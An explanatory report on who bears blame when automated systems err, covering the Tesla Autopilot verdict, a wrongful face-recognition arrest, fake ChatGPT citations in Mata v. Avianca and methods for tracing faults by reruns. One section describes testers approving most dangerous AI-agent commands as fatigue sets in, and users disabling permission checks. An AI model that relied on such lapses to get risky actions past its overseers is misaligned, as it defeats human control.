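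Agreement with a wrong output is equally ambiguous. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, which tested residents with advice from a language model, counted a response as automation bias if it matched the model's incorrect suggestion. That count also includes residents who would have made the same error without the advice. Investigators of a single patient's case face the same difficulty unless the software recorded the doctor's opinion before showing her the score.

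### Approving an AI agent's commands

Someone who supervises an AI agent may have to approve hundreds of small actions a day, whereas a radiologist makes one judgement per image. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software and traditionally asked before running many commands. The high approval rate alone is little evidence of user error, since most of the commands were probably safe.

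Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it, while an automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after they had answered 50 or more requests.

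The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose company depends on the code. Low stakes might explain why the testers caught so few commands overall, but they are a weaker explanation for the decline during a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with the automated check.

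Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they are capable of refusing. Plans may need changing more often than commands do. But a plan also describes the work in terms the user cares about, while a permission request interrupts the work for approval of one technical step. This supports the device engineers' view that someone who approves a dangerous command on the sixtieth request has made a use error, which the previous fifty-nine requests helped to cause.

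Users are also responsible for some of the risk. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of them had at some point bypassed the permission system or told it to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer. The users chose to do this, although the product gave them the option.

The automated check also changes who is responsible for an error. Anthropic can describe a user's approval of a dangerous command as a fault outside its product, but if the check lets the command through, the fault is in the product itself. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so some errors will continue to have both human and automated causes.

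### When the overseer can fairly take the blame

It is fair to hold an operator responsible for failing to stop an error only if she had a real chance to stop it. That requires information, time, competence and authority.

The operator needs sources of information beyond the output, such as the patient, the original image or the age of a record. A doctor lacks such information if her screen hides that the software filled in half the blood results. The operator also needs enough time to use the information, which the air traffic controller in Larwood and colleagues' example lacked.

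Competence includes being able to do the task and knowing how the system tends to fail. A hospital that has a newly qualified radiologist work alone with an AI tool should expect that she may follow its wrong suggestions. Authority has to exist in practice. The attendant on the Las Vegas shuttle had none because the controller was locked away, and the caseworkers who use Avola may have authority formally but not in practice.

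The employer or designer controls most of these conditions. Accident investigators often also apply a substitution test, in which they ask whether a competent colleague with the same screen, training and workload would probably have caught the error. If most would have missed it, the operator differs from her colleagues mainly in having been on duty. The test can excuse too much when a whole department has stopped doing a check that everyone knows is necessary. In that case the operator should still answer for her violation, and her managers should answer for tolerating it.

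### The argument against relying on human oversight

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight often protect agencies and vendors rather than the public. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The rules therefore provide false reassurance, and an agency can justify adopting a dubious algorithm by saying that a person will make the final decision. If that decision is wrong, the agency and the vendor can both blame that person, whom the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish would describe as a "moral crumple zone".

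Green would require the agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case before it went ahead.

There are still good reasons to keep a named person responsible. A family that has lost someone needs a person who must explain what happened, which a process cannot do. A doctor who has to sign a decision also has grounds to refuse when she lacks the time or information to make it. Responsibility may also improve attention. In a 2000 experiment with a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they expected to account for their accuracy or overall performance.

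That experiment does not show that responsibility can make up for missing information or a locked controller, and Green's criticism is strongest where agencies assume that it can. Anthropic's results support him. The testers let through six out of seven dangerous commands, so a rule that a person must approve every command would be weaker than it looks.

The two positions are compatible if an agency has to test its overseers before it relies on them. It could plant known errors among real cases, as Dratsch and Anthropic did in their experiments, and count how many of the errors the overseers catch. Airports already test security staff this way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto scans of real luggage. If most overseers fail, the agency should change the job or abandon the system. If most succeed, it is reasonable to expect the named person to answer for an error she missed, though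 the designer may have to answer for it too.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A fatal crash in Florida shows how an operator can be plainly at fault and still share responsibility with the designer. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo. He had switched on Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls the car's speed but requires an attentive driver. Autopilot would not exceed 45 miles per hour on such roads, so he pressed the accelerator, which overrode the speed control but not the steering, and reached 62. He was on the phone to an airline when he dropped the phone and bent down to find it, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla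 to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely hurt.

#### What the driver did

McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about eleven seconds' drive at his speed. He knew he was responsible for driving safely and that the car would not stop for signs. He had the information, time, competence and authority to prevent the crash, so it is fair to hold him responsible.

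The car had also locked the driver out of Autopilot 23 times in three months for inattentive driving, including once on that trip. He frequently pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched Autopilot on again. He testified that he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car. In Reason's terms, that expectation was a mistake, while his speeding and phone use were violations.

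#### What the design allowed

Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on roads like Card Sound Road. Tesla recorded McGee's misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. On the final approach, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound a warning. Just over a minute earlier, the dashboard had displayed a message that cruise control would not brake. Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before the impact and showed another visual alert, but McGee was looking at the floor.

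After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that Tesla and other carmakers address these weaknesses by restricting such systems to the conditions they were built for and finding better ways to detect inattention. Tesla did not respond. The federal road-safety regulator later concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive and that its name was misleading. Those conclusions came after the 2019 crash, so they are weaker evidence of what Tesla should have known at the time.

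The medical-device standard does not apply to cars, but its definition of abnormal use is useful for framing the central dispute. McGee broke the rules deliberately, and whether Tesla should share the blame depends on whether it still had a reasonable way to stop him. The plaintiffs, Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo, proposed three ways: software that blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

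The plaintiffs' weakest point was causation. Their experts accepted that McGee could have been distracted and crashed without Autopilot, as other drivers had at the same stop sign. One expert, Mary Cummings, believed he had become complacent because he trusted the car. She thought the stricter lockout Tesla introduced in a later recall would "probably" have kept him off Autopilot that day, but admitted she could not know whether he would then have left his phone alone. A driver is plausibly more willing to reach for something on the floor when the car is steering, but there is no way to confirm that this was true of McGee.

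#### The verdict

Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation before trial. She let the jury consider defective design, inadequate warnings and punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. As Fortune (2025) reported, she wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla acted "in reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximise profit.

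In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at 129 million dollars, which made Tesla's share 42.57 million. It also awarded 200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to 242.57 million dollars. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum.

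Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking. The Benavides trial was the first in which the victims were outside the car, according to Marquette Law School's account before the trial. They had not chosen to use Autopilot, and no manual or dashboard message could have warned them.

#### Tesla's arguments

Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict. It argued that McGee alone caused the crash, that the car was not defective and that its warnings were clear. It also said that the plaintiffs' lawyers had prejudiced the jury with evidence about Elon Musk's predictions, unrelated crashes and Tesla's handling of data from the car.

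The undisputed facts alone make it hard to accept that McGee was the only cause. His recklessness was enough to make him responsible, but it does not rule out a design that made the recklessness easier or more dangerous. Tesla's stronger argument is that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped in these circumstances. Florida law requires juries to judge a design by what was possible when the company made it. This argument is a good answer to the demand for braking outside the lane, but it is less convincing on the other two features, because Tesla's own manual already excluded the road. General Motors had also introduced a system in 2017 that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check the driver's attention.

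The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) objects more broadly that a manufacturer could reduce its liability by leaving out driver assistance, even if that assistance would save lives. This is because the plaintiffs argued that this car needed these features because it had Autopilot, not that every car needed them. The concern is reasonable, but a car that steers itself also changes what its driver does, so it may need protections that an ordinary car does not. Similarly, a hospital that introduces an AI tool may need new checks.

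#### The appeal

In a ruling made public on 20 February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then took the case to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit.

Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for limits on punitive damages, argued that Florida law does not allow such damages when a manufacturer has met industry standards, tried to reduce the risks and was less at fault than someone else. It relied on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the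 judgment or at least reduce the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

Part of the dispute is about whether the driver's share of the fault should lower the limit on Tesla's punitive damages. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. Bloom based the cap on the full $129 million in compensation, which would allow up to $387 million, so the $200 million award stood. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce would base it on Tesla's $42.57 million share, which gives a cap of $127.71 million. It points out that, under Bloom's method, a company that was 1 per cent responsible for a $1 million loss would pay $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. The counterargument is that punitive damages punish the company's own conduct, and a driver's recklessness does not make that conduct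 less reckless.

Tesla and the Chamber also argue that the US Constitution caps the punitive award at the compensation Tesla owes, which would reduce the total to about 85 million dollars. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. A smaller punitive award would not change the 67 and 33 per cent shares. Tesla can remove its share only by persuading the judges that the jury had no sound basis for finding the car defective or for linking a defect to the crash, or by winning a new trial and persuading another jury.

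## Outputs that are misread

A misreading is a false belief about what a machine's output means, whereas McGee's false belief was about what Autopilot would do. Unlike automation bias, a misreading can persist even when the user checks carefully. For example, a doctor who takes "low risk" to mean "safe at home" may confirm that the score belongs to the right patient and then discharge her for the wrong reason.

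The model may have met its specification in every one of these invented examples.

| Output | What it means | How a reader may take it |
|---|---|---|
| A sepsis score of 80 out of 100 | The patient scores higher than 80 per cent of past patients | She has an 80 per cent chance of sepsis |
| "High risk of reoffending" | About 60 in 100 similar defendants reoffended | This defendant will reoffend |
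| A list of faces | These stored photographs look most like the image | The culprit is on the list |
| A fluent, detailed answer | The model calculated that these words were likely | Someone or something has checked the answer |
| A court case with a name and a page reference | Generated text in the form of a citation | A search found this case |

A ranking score only puts cases in order, but users may misread it as a probability. If 7 in 100 patients develop sepsis, a patient who scores higher than 80 per cent of the others might still have only a one-in-ten chance of developing it. A good AUC does not rule out this misreading, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores and would stay the same if every score were halved.

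A correct probability can mislead if someone reads it as a definite prediction. Of 100 defendants with a 60 per cent risk of reoffending, about 40 will not reoffend. Labels make this harder to see. If the software displays "high risk" for anything above 50 per cent, a judge sees the same label for a defendant at 51 per cent and one at 99 per cent.

### Why a face match is usually the wrong person

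Police use face searches to try to identify unknown suspects. The software compares an image of the suspect with stored photographs, gives each photograph a similarity score, and returns the highest-scoring ones. A match may prove little, as an example with invented figures shows.

Suppose the police search 1,000,000 photographs of different people, and the software wrongly matches an innocent person once in every 100,000 comparisons. The search will return about 10 innocent people. Suppose also that there is a 0.5 probability that the culprit is in the database, and a 0.9 probability that the software finds him if he is. On average, the search then returns 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 culprits. The chance that any one returned candidate is the culprit is

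$$\frac{0.45}{0.45 + 10} \approx 0.043$$

or about 4 per cent.

The error rate of 1 in 100,000 is the chance of matching any one innocent person, and the search compared a million photographs. A detective might misread the rate as the chance that the match is wrong. A larger database produces more false matches. A search of 10 million photographs would return about 100 innocent people, and each candidate would have less than a 1 per cent chance of being the culprit, even if the culprit were certain to be in the database.

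Independent evidence changes the result quickly. Suppose the police find out which candidates were in the city on the day of the crime, and this rules out nine in ten of the innocent ones. About one innocent person remains, and the chance that each remaining candidate is the culprit rises to 0.45 ÷ 1.45, or 31 per cent. A second independent check that rules out the same share raises it to 82 per cent. A witness's statement that a candidate looks like the culprit is much weaker evidence, because the software chose all the candidates for that resemblance.

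### The arrest of Robert Williams

On 2 October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. A security camera filmed him from above, in poor light, with a baseball cap shading his face. In *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*, King (2023) analysed the images for lawyers representing Robert Williams, whom police later arrested. He estimated that the face measured 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Leading suppliers had told him that false matches become much more likely when there are fewer than 35 pixels between the eyes.

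#### From 486 candidates to one name

In March 2019 the Detroit police asked the Michigan State Police to run the search. An analyst there used two algorithms to search about 49 million photographs, and each returned 243 candidates. An expired driving-licence photograph of Williams came ninth on one list, and he was not on the other. His current licence photograph was in the same database, but neither algorithm returned it. A separate search of an FBI system returned no candidates.

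State police staff testified that each algorithm returns either 243 candidates or none, so the long lists did not mean that the software had found many good matches. King quotes the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests such software, as saying that systems that return a set number of candidates have a false-positive rate of 100 per cent. This is because a search for someone who is not in the database still produces names.

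The analyst compared the faces by eye and chose Williams. She rated the image "poor" and recorded that eight features, including the hairline, ears and jawline, were hidden or obstructed. She sent the comparison to a supervisor, who approved it four minutes later.

The state police then sent Detroit a report that named only Williams. According to the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union and other lawyers filed for him, the report stated in capital letters that it was "not a positive identification" and did not justify an arrest. It left out the similarity score and all the other candidates, so the Detroit detectives saw only Williams's photograph and the warning.

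#### Checks that repeated the match

Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May. He put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who had not been in the shop but had watched the same video. The complaint alleges that another detective had already told her about the match. She compared the six photographs with a still from the video and picked Williams. The line-up therefore repeated the software's comparison, with the same poor image, instead of testing it.

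Bussa's request for a warrant stated that facial recognition "came back with a hit" for Williams. According to the complaint, the request did not disclose that the contractor was not an eyewitness or that the image was blurred. The prosecutor and the magistrate who approved the warrant also read the search result, but in Bussa's words and without the state police's warning.

Officers arrested Williams on 9 January 2020 outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. The complaint says he was driving home from work outside Detroit when the thief was in the shop, and that Bussa never checked where he was at the time. Prosecutors later dropped the charge. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* calls the case the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to result from a false face match.

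#### Ignored or misunderstood

King concluded that the detectives "either ignored or did not understand" the printed warning. They committed a violation if they understood it and went ahead, but misread the output if they thought the software had identified the thief. The word "hit" suggests a misreading, but a detective who understood the warning might still have used it to finish the case.

The complaint alleges that Bussa had no training in how face recognition works and that Detroit had no policy on it at the time of the search. If he misread the report, the department shares the fault, and so do the state police, who reduced 486 candidates to one name. The image was also too poor to search, which is an input fault. King recommends a "quality gate" that would keep such images out of the system.

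The software returned faces that resembled a blurred image, as its operators had set it up to do. According to the complaint, officers later admitted that "the computer got it wrong". The misreading is an external fault if the system is defined as the software, but an internal one if the system is the Detroit police department, in which case blaming the computer treats the department's own error as external. James Craig, the police chief at the time, understood the technology's limits better. He said that if the police used it alone to identify someone, "96 percent of the time it would misidentify". His figure matches the illustration above only by coincidence.

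#### The settlement

Detroit settled in June 2024 and agreed to pay Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). According to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024), several of the terms make a misreading less likely or less harmful. Police may not hold a line-up based on a face search alone, and a search plus a line-up is never enough for a warrant. Detectives must document independent evidence and get two supervisors to sign. Search forms must record the image quality and how many other photographs of the candidate were in the database but failed to come up. In Williams's case, that entry would have revealed that the search had not matched his current licence.

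Detroit must also train its officers and audit every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. In April 2026 Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported that Detroit's police were running fewer face searches under the tighter policies. Fewer searches give officers fewer chances to misread a result, but officers may not understand the remaining results any better.

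### Later arrests

Counts of similar cases differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* describes Robert Dillon, who sued in June 2026, as the fifteenth person wrongfully arrested after a face match. These counts are minimums because they include only cases that became public. The ACLU of Georgia attributes at least seven of the arrests to line-ups that the search result had tainted.

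In Dillon's case the system returned a "93 percent match", according to Biometric Update. King explains that a similarity score does not correspond directly to any statistical degree of confidence, and that each algorithm has its own scale. A detective could easily misread the score as meaning that there was only a 7 per cent chance of error. Police arrested Dillon nine months after the incident, but prosecutors filed no charges.

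Two more lawsuits made news in the autumn. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* (McConvey, 2026) describes one of them, in which the woman alleges that police in North Dakota treated a facial recognition match as sufficient grounds for arrest on its own. She spent six months in jail.

The other suit concerns Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge let his suit against the detective proceed. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Even this wording overstates what the software does, because a face search reaches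 no conclusion about who committed a crime. According to the complaint, the department's policy already treated matches only as leads, so a written rule was not enough to prevent the arrest.

### What people think language models know

A language model's answer usually comes without a score, so readers judge its reliability from the wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well readers do this. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025).

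The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States and gave each 40 questions with a model's answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions. Participants saw the question and the model's explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigned internally to its answer. Participants could not see this probability.

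They used two measures. The calibration error sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and compares that confidence with the share that were correct:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert c_m - a_m \rvert$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $N$ is the total, $c_m$ is the average confidence in the group and $a_m$ is the share that were correct. Suppose someone rates 20 answers at 90 per cent and another 20 at 60 per cent, and 12 in each group are correct. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.15. The other measure is the AUC, which here is the chance that a correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a wrong one.

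| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanation | People, wording matched to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | Calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

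People who read the models' ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities were a fairly good guide to which were right. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by trusting the models too much. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

The last column comes from a second group of participants, who saw explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". The researchers kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. In these ratings, people were better at judging the answers on both measures. This was a simulation, and the researchers chose the confidence levels for each phrase using the same data, which may make the result look better than it should. For GPT-3.5, however, the average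 result across all the levels they tried was still better than the result with ordinary explanations.

The size of the overconfidence may not carry over to everyday use. The researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. GPT-4o mini got 85 per cent right on a broader sample of trivia questions, and people who expected that accuracy would look overconfident in the experiment. The three models are also old. But high expectations don't explain the low AUC as easily, because AUC measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever their overall level of trust.

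Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make participants' own answers more accurate, because they lacked the knowledge to find better ones. On the multiple-choice questions, 82 per cent of participants' answers agreed with the model's. When participants disagreed with the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. An investigator who finds a misreading therefore still has to ask whether a reader who understood the output could have done anything differently.

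Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may cause some of the problem. Developers adjust models towards answers that people prefer, and people tend to prefer long and detailed ones. If that is right, the developer's choices cause some of readers' misplaced trust.

Displaying a model's confidence also has limits. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites a method of estimating confidence that averaged an AUC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. In its worked example, a developer who wanted to cut the error rate from 25 to 5 per cent by withholding doubtful answers would have to discard more than half of the correct ones. Some wrong answers will therefore carry high confidence. A reader who trusts one of these answers has understood the display correctly, and the error is in the model's estimate.

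### The lawyer who took ChatGPT for a search engine

A search engine returns documents that exist, whereas a language model working alone generates text that resembles its training data. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer with about 30 years' experience, did not know the difference when he used ChatGPT in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca. His client, Roberto Mata, said a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca argued that Mata had sued too late.

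Judge Castel's 2023 ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*, on whether to punish the lawyers, describes what Schwartz believed about ChatGPT. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed that it was "like a super search engine". He asked it to argue that the time limit did not apply, and then to "show me more cases". It produced excerpts from court decisions, with judges' names and page references, but at least six of the decisions did not exist.

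Schwartz's false belief also led him to discount evidence against it. He testified that when he could not find one of the cases, *Varghese*, he thought "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere" and that it might be unpublished or hard to access. That guess would have been reasonable if he had been using a real search engine.

The misreading explains the first filing better than it explains the lawyers' later conduct. In March the airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find the cases, and in April the court ordered Schwartz's side to produce them. Schwartz's side submitted excerpts from ChatGPT and did not admit the truth until late May. Schwartz claimed that, until he read a further court order dated 4 May, he could not imagine that the cases were invented. Castel rejected this claim and found that the lawyers on Schwartz's side had acted in bad faith. He added that the record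 "would look quite different" if they had admitted the problem early.

His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing after checking its style but read none of the cited decisions, because he had worked with him for more than 25 years and trusted him. LoDuca's error was failing to check another lawyer's work, not holding a false belief about ChatGPT's output.

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, which can make this misreading harder to avoid. A reader may follow one link to a real case and assume that every other citation in the answer came from the same search.

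### When a misreading is a design fault

Manufacturers and readers can dispute who is at fault for almost any misreading, because it can be blamed on either the reader or the display. Trials with representative users offer a way to decide. If those users also misread the display, the interface failed. If nearly all of them understand it, an investigator has better grounds to look at the individual reader, or at the employer who should have trained her.

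Testing the report on Williams would require detectives, since the engineers who build face-search software already know what a match means. Each detective would get a realistic report and answer questions such as "Of 100 people named in reports like this one, how many committed the crime?" and "What would you do next?" Asking only whether they had seen the warning would reveal little, because a detective can repeat the words "investigative lead" and still believe that the software has found the thief. The detectives' answers would help to distinguish between the two explanations that King left open. A detective who explained the warning correctly but would still request a warrant would be ignoring it, while one who said that 95 of the 100 were guilty would have misunderstood it.

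Steyvers and colleagues showed that such a trial is practical. They asked people what they thought an output meant, compared their answers with the truth, changed the wording and measured again. A manufacturer could do the same before each release.

A trial with more participants is more likely to reveal a misreading. If one user in ten misreads a display, a trial with 15 people has about a 79 per cent chance of including at least one such user, and a trial with 30 people has about a 96 per cent chance. The manufacturer should also decide in advance how many misreadings it will accept, because otherwise it may call any result a success. The limit should be stricter for a display that can lead to an arrest than for one that recommends films.

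People may read more carefully in a trial than at the end of a night shift, so a display that passes the trial may still be misread at work. The trial should also include people who receive the output second-hand, such as the magistrate in Williams's case. A manufacturer cannot control how a detective paraphrases a result, but it can print the number of candidates and the image quality beside the name, where they are harder to leave out. EU law gives providers of high-risk systems a related duty to explain the systems' outputs to deployers.

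### Must professionals know their tools?

Manufacturers can reply that professionals have a duty to understand the tools they use. Castel similarly sees nothing inherently improper in lawyers using a reliable AI tool, but says court rules give them a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file. This argument is especially strong for general-purpose chatbots, because their makers cannot test them with every profession that might use them.

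The case for blaming the professional is weaker when they have no way to learn what the output means. Bussa's department had not trained him, and the report did not show the score or the other candidates. He could have asked for them but, according to the complaint, never did. But a detective who does not know that a search returns hundreds of faces has little reason to ask about the rest. If most trained detectives misread the same report in a trial, telling them to know the tool better would not fix the problem.

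Professionals also have a duty to make checks that don't require understanding the AI tool. Schwartz could have avoided citing fake cases by reading each decision in full before relying on it, as lawyers had to do before chatbots existed. Bussa could have asked where Williams was on the day of the theft. It is fair to hold both men responsible for skipping those checks, even if the output was easy to misread. The designer of a misleading display is still responsible for it, because the next reader may have no independent way to check the output.

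## Finding out which fault occurred

Faulty training data, a bad input, a use error and a misread output can all lead to the same wrong decision, so an investigator can rarely identify the fault from the outcome alone. To tell them apart, the investigator changes one thing at a time and checks whether the result changes.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a case in which no single part seems to have failed. A maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it. Suppose the technician services wind turbines and asks how tightly to fasten the blade bolts. The screen shows a turning force of 400 newton-metres, and she follows it, but the manufacturer had since raised the figure to 600. Weeks later the bolts work loose and a blade cracks.

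### Preserve the evidence

Before anyone updates the software, the investigator copies everything needed for a rerun. The input includes the technician's question, the developer's hidden instructions to the model, and the passages the search tool retrieved. The investigator also needs the model's version and settings, an image of the screen as the technician saw it, and a record of what she did and when. The image matters because software can round a number or cut off a warning after the model produces its answer. If the screen and the model's answer differ, the product's software has a fault outside the four sources.

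These records can mislead. A supplier may replace a model without changing its name. If two computers' clocks differ by a few minutes, the technician may seem to have acted before she got the answer. Pan and colleagues warn that evidence about one configuration may no longer hold once someone changes the prompt, the model or a tool. A test of today's assistant may therefore reveal little about the one she used.

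### Check the input against the world

The investigator then compares each input with a source outside the system, such as the turbine's model-number plate or the manufacturer's copy of the procedure. A mismatch points to an input fault. Here, the search tool supplied the old procedure.

The comparison has to use the facts as of the day of the repair. If the manufacturer had raised the figure a week later, the old procedure would have been the right one to retrieve. Only a rerun can show which errors mattered, because a false input may have made no difference. For example, the technician might have typed the wrong site name when every site uses the same bolts.

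### Rerun the case with the input corrected

The investigator replaces the old procedure with the current one and keeps everything else the same. If the answer changes from 400 to 600, the input was probably at fault. If it stays at 400, the investigator examines the model next.

A language model can answer differently each time, so one rerun is not enough. Suppose the model gives the wrong figure 40 per cent of the time with either procedure. A single rerun with the current procedure then has a 60 per cent chance of producing the right figure, and the investigator would wrongly credit the change in procedure. It is safer to run each procedure, say, 20 times. If the wrong figure appears 18 times with the old procedure and once with the current one, the procedure made the difference. If it appears eight times with the old procedure and seven with the current one, there is no sign that the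 procedure mattered.

The investigator also needs to confirm that an unchanged rerun reproduces the original case. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in a simulated environment for AI agents whose tools failed at random. They used a fixed script in place of a model, saved the environment at 24 points and restarted it from each. Five copies restarted from the same point always matched one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved files left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, every rerun matched the original run.

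Reruns can therefore agree with each other and still all differ from the original run. The final score was the same in every case, so an investigator who compared only outcomes would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who relies on reruns to report how closely an unedited rerun matches the original. An exact match may be impossible when another company hosts the model, in which case the investigator has to compare how often each answer occurs.

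### Rerun it on another model

Suppose the assistant still answers 400 when its input includes the current procedure. The investigator can give the same input to other models. If they answer 600, the fault is probably in the original model, perhaps because its training data contained many copies of the old manual.

This comparison cannot separate the effect of training data from other differences between the models, such as their size or design. A better test is to retrain the same model with only the suspect material changed, as in the health spending study, where researchers replaced the label. Retraining a large language model is usually too expensive, but methods that trace an output to training examples can help identify which material to suspect. Comparing models can also miss a fault in the training data. If every model answers 400, they may all have learned from the same old manuals.

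### Ask other readers and reconstruct the operator's work

Now suppose the screen had shown "first pass: 400", and the technician stopped there, although a second pass should have followed. The investigator can run a small comprehension trial by showing the same screen to other qualified technicians and asking what they would do. If most of them would also stop at 400, the wording probably caused the misreading. Technicians who know about the cracked blade will look for a trap, so the investigator should mix the screen with ordinary ones and not mention the accident.

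The last step is to compare what the technician did with her instructions and the time she had. If she was required to check the figure against the manufacturer's website and had an hour to spare but didn't check, that suggests a use error. If the job sheet allowed ten minutes for work that takes twenty, that suggests the fault lies with whoever wrote the schedule. The log may show that she closed the answer after eight seconds, but it doesn't show why she did.

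Investigators have to use the instructions that were in force on the day. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that findings become arbitrary when investigators infer duties from hindsight. An inspector who signed off the bolts is responsible for the outdated procedure only if somebody had given him the job of checking it, even if he could have noticed it was outdated.

### When one fault hides another

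Changing one thing at a time fails when two faults are each enough to produce the error, because correcting one leaves the other in place. For example, the search tool may retrieve the old procedure, and the model may also have learned the old figure so firmly that it repeats that figure whatever the tool retrieves.

| Procedure supplied | Model | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Original | 400 |
| Current | Original | 400 |
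| Old | Retrained on current manuals | 400 |
| Current | Retrained on current manuals | 600 |

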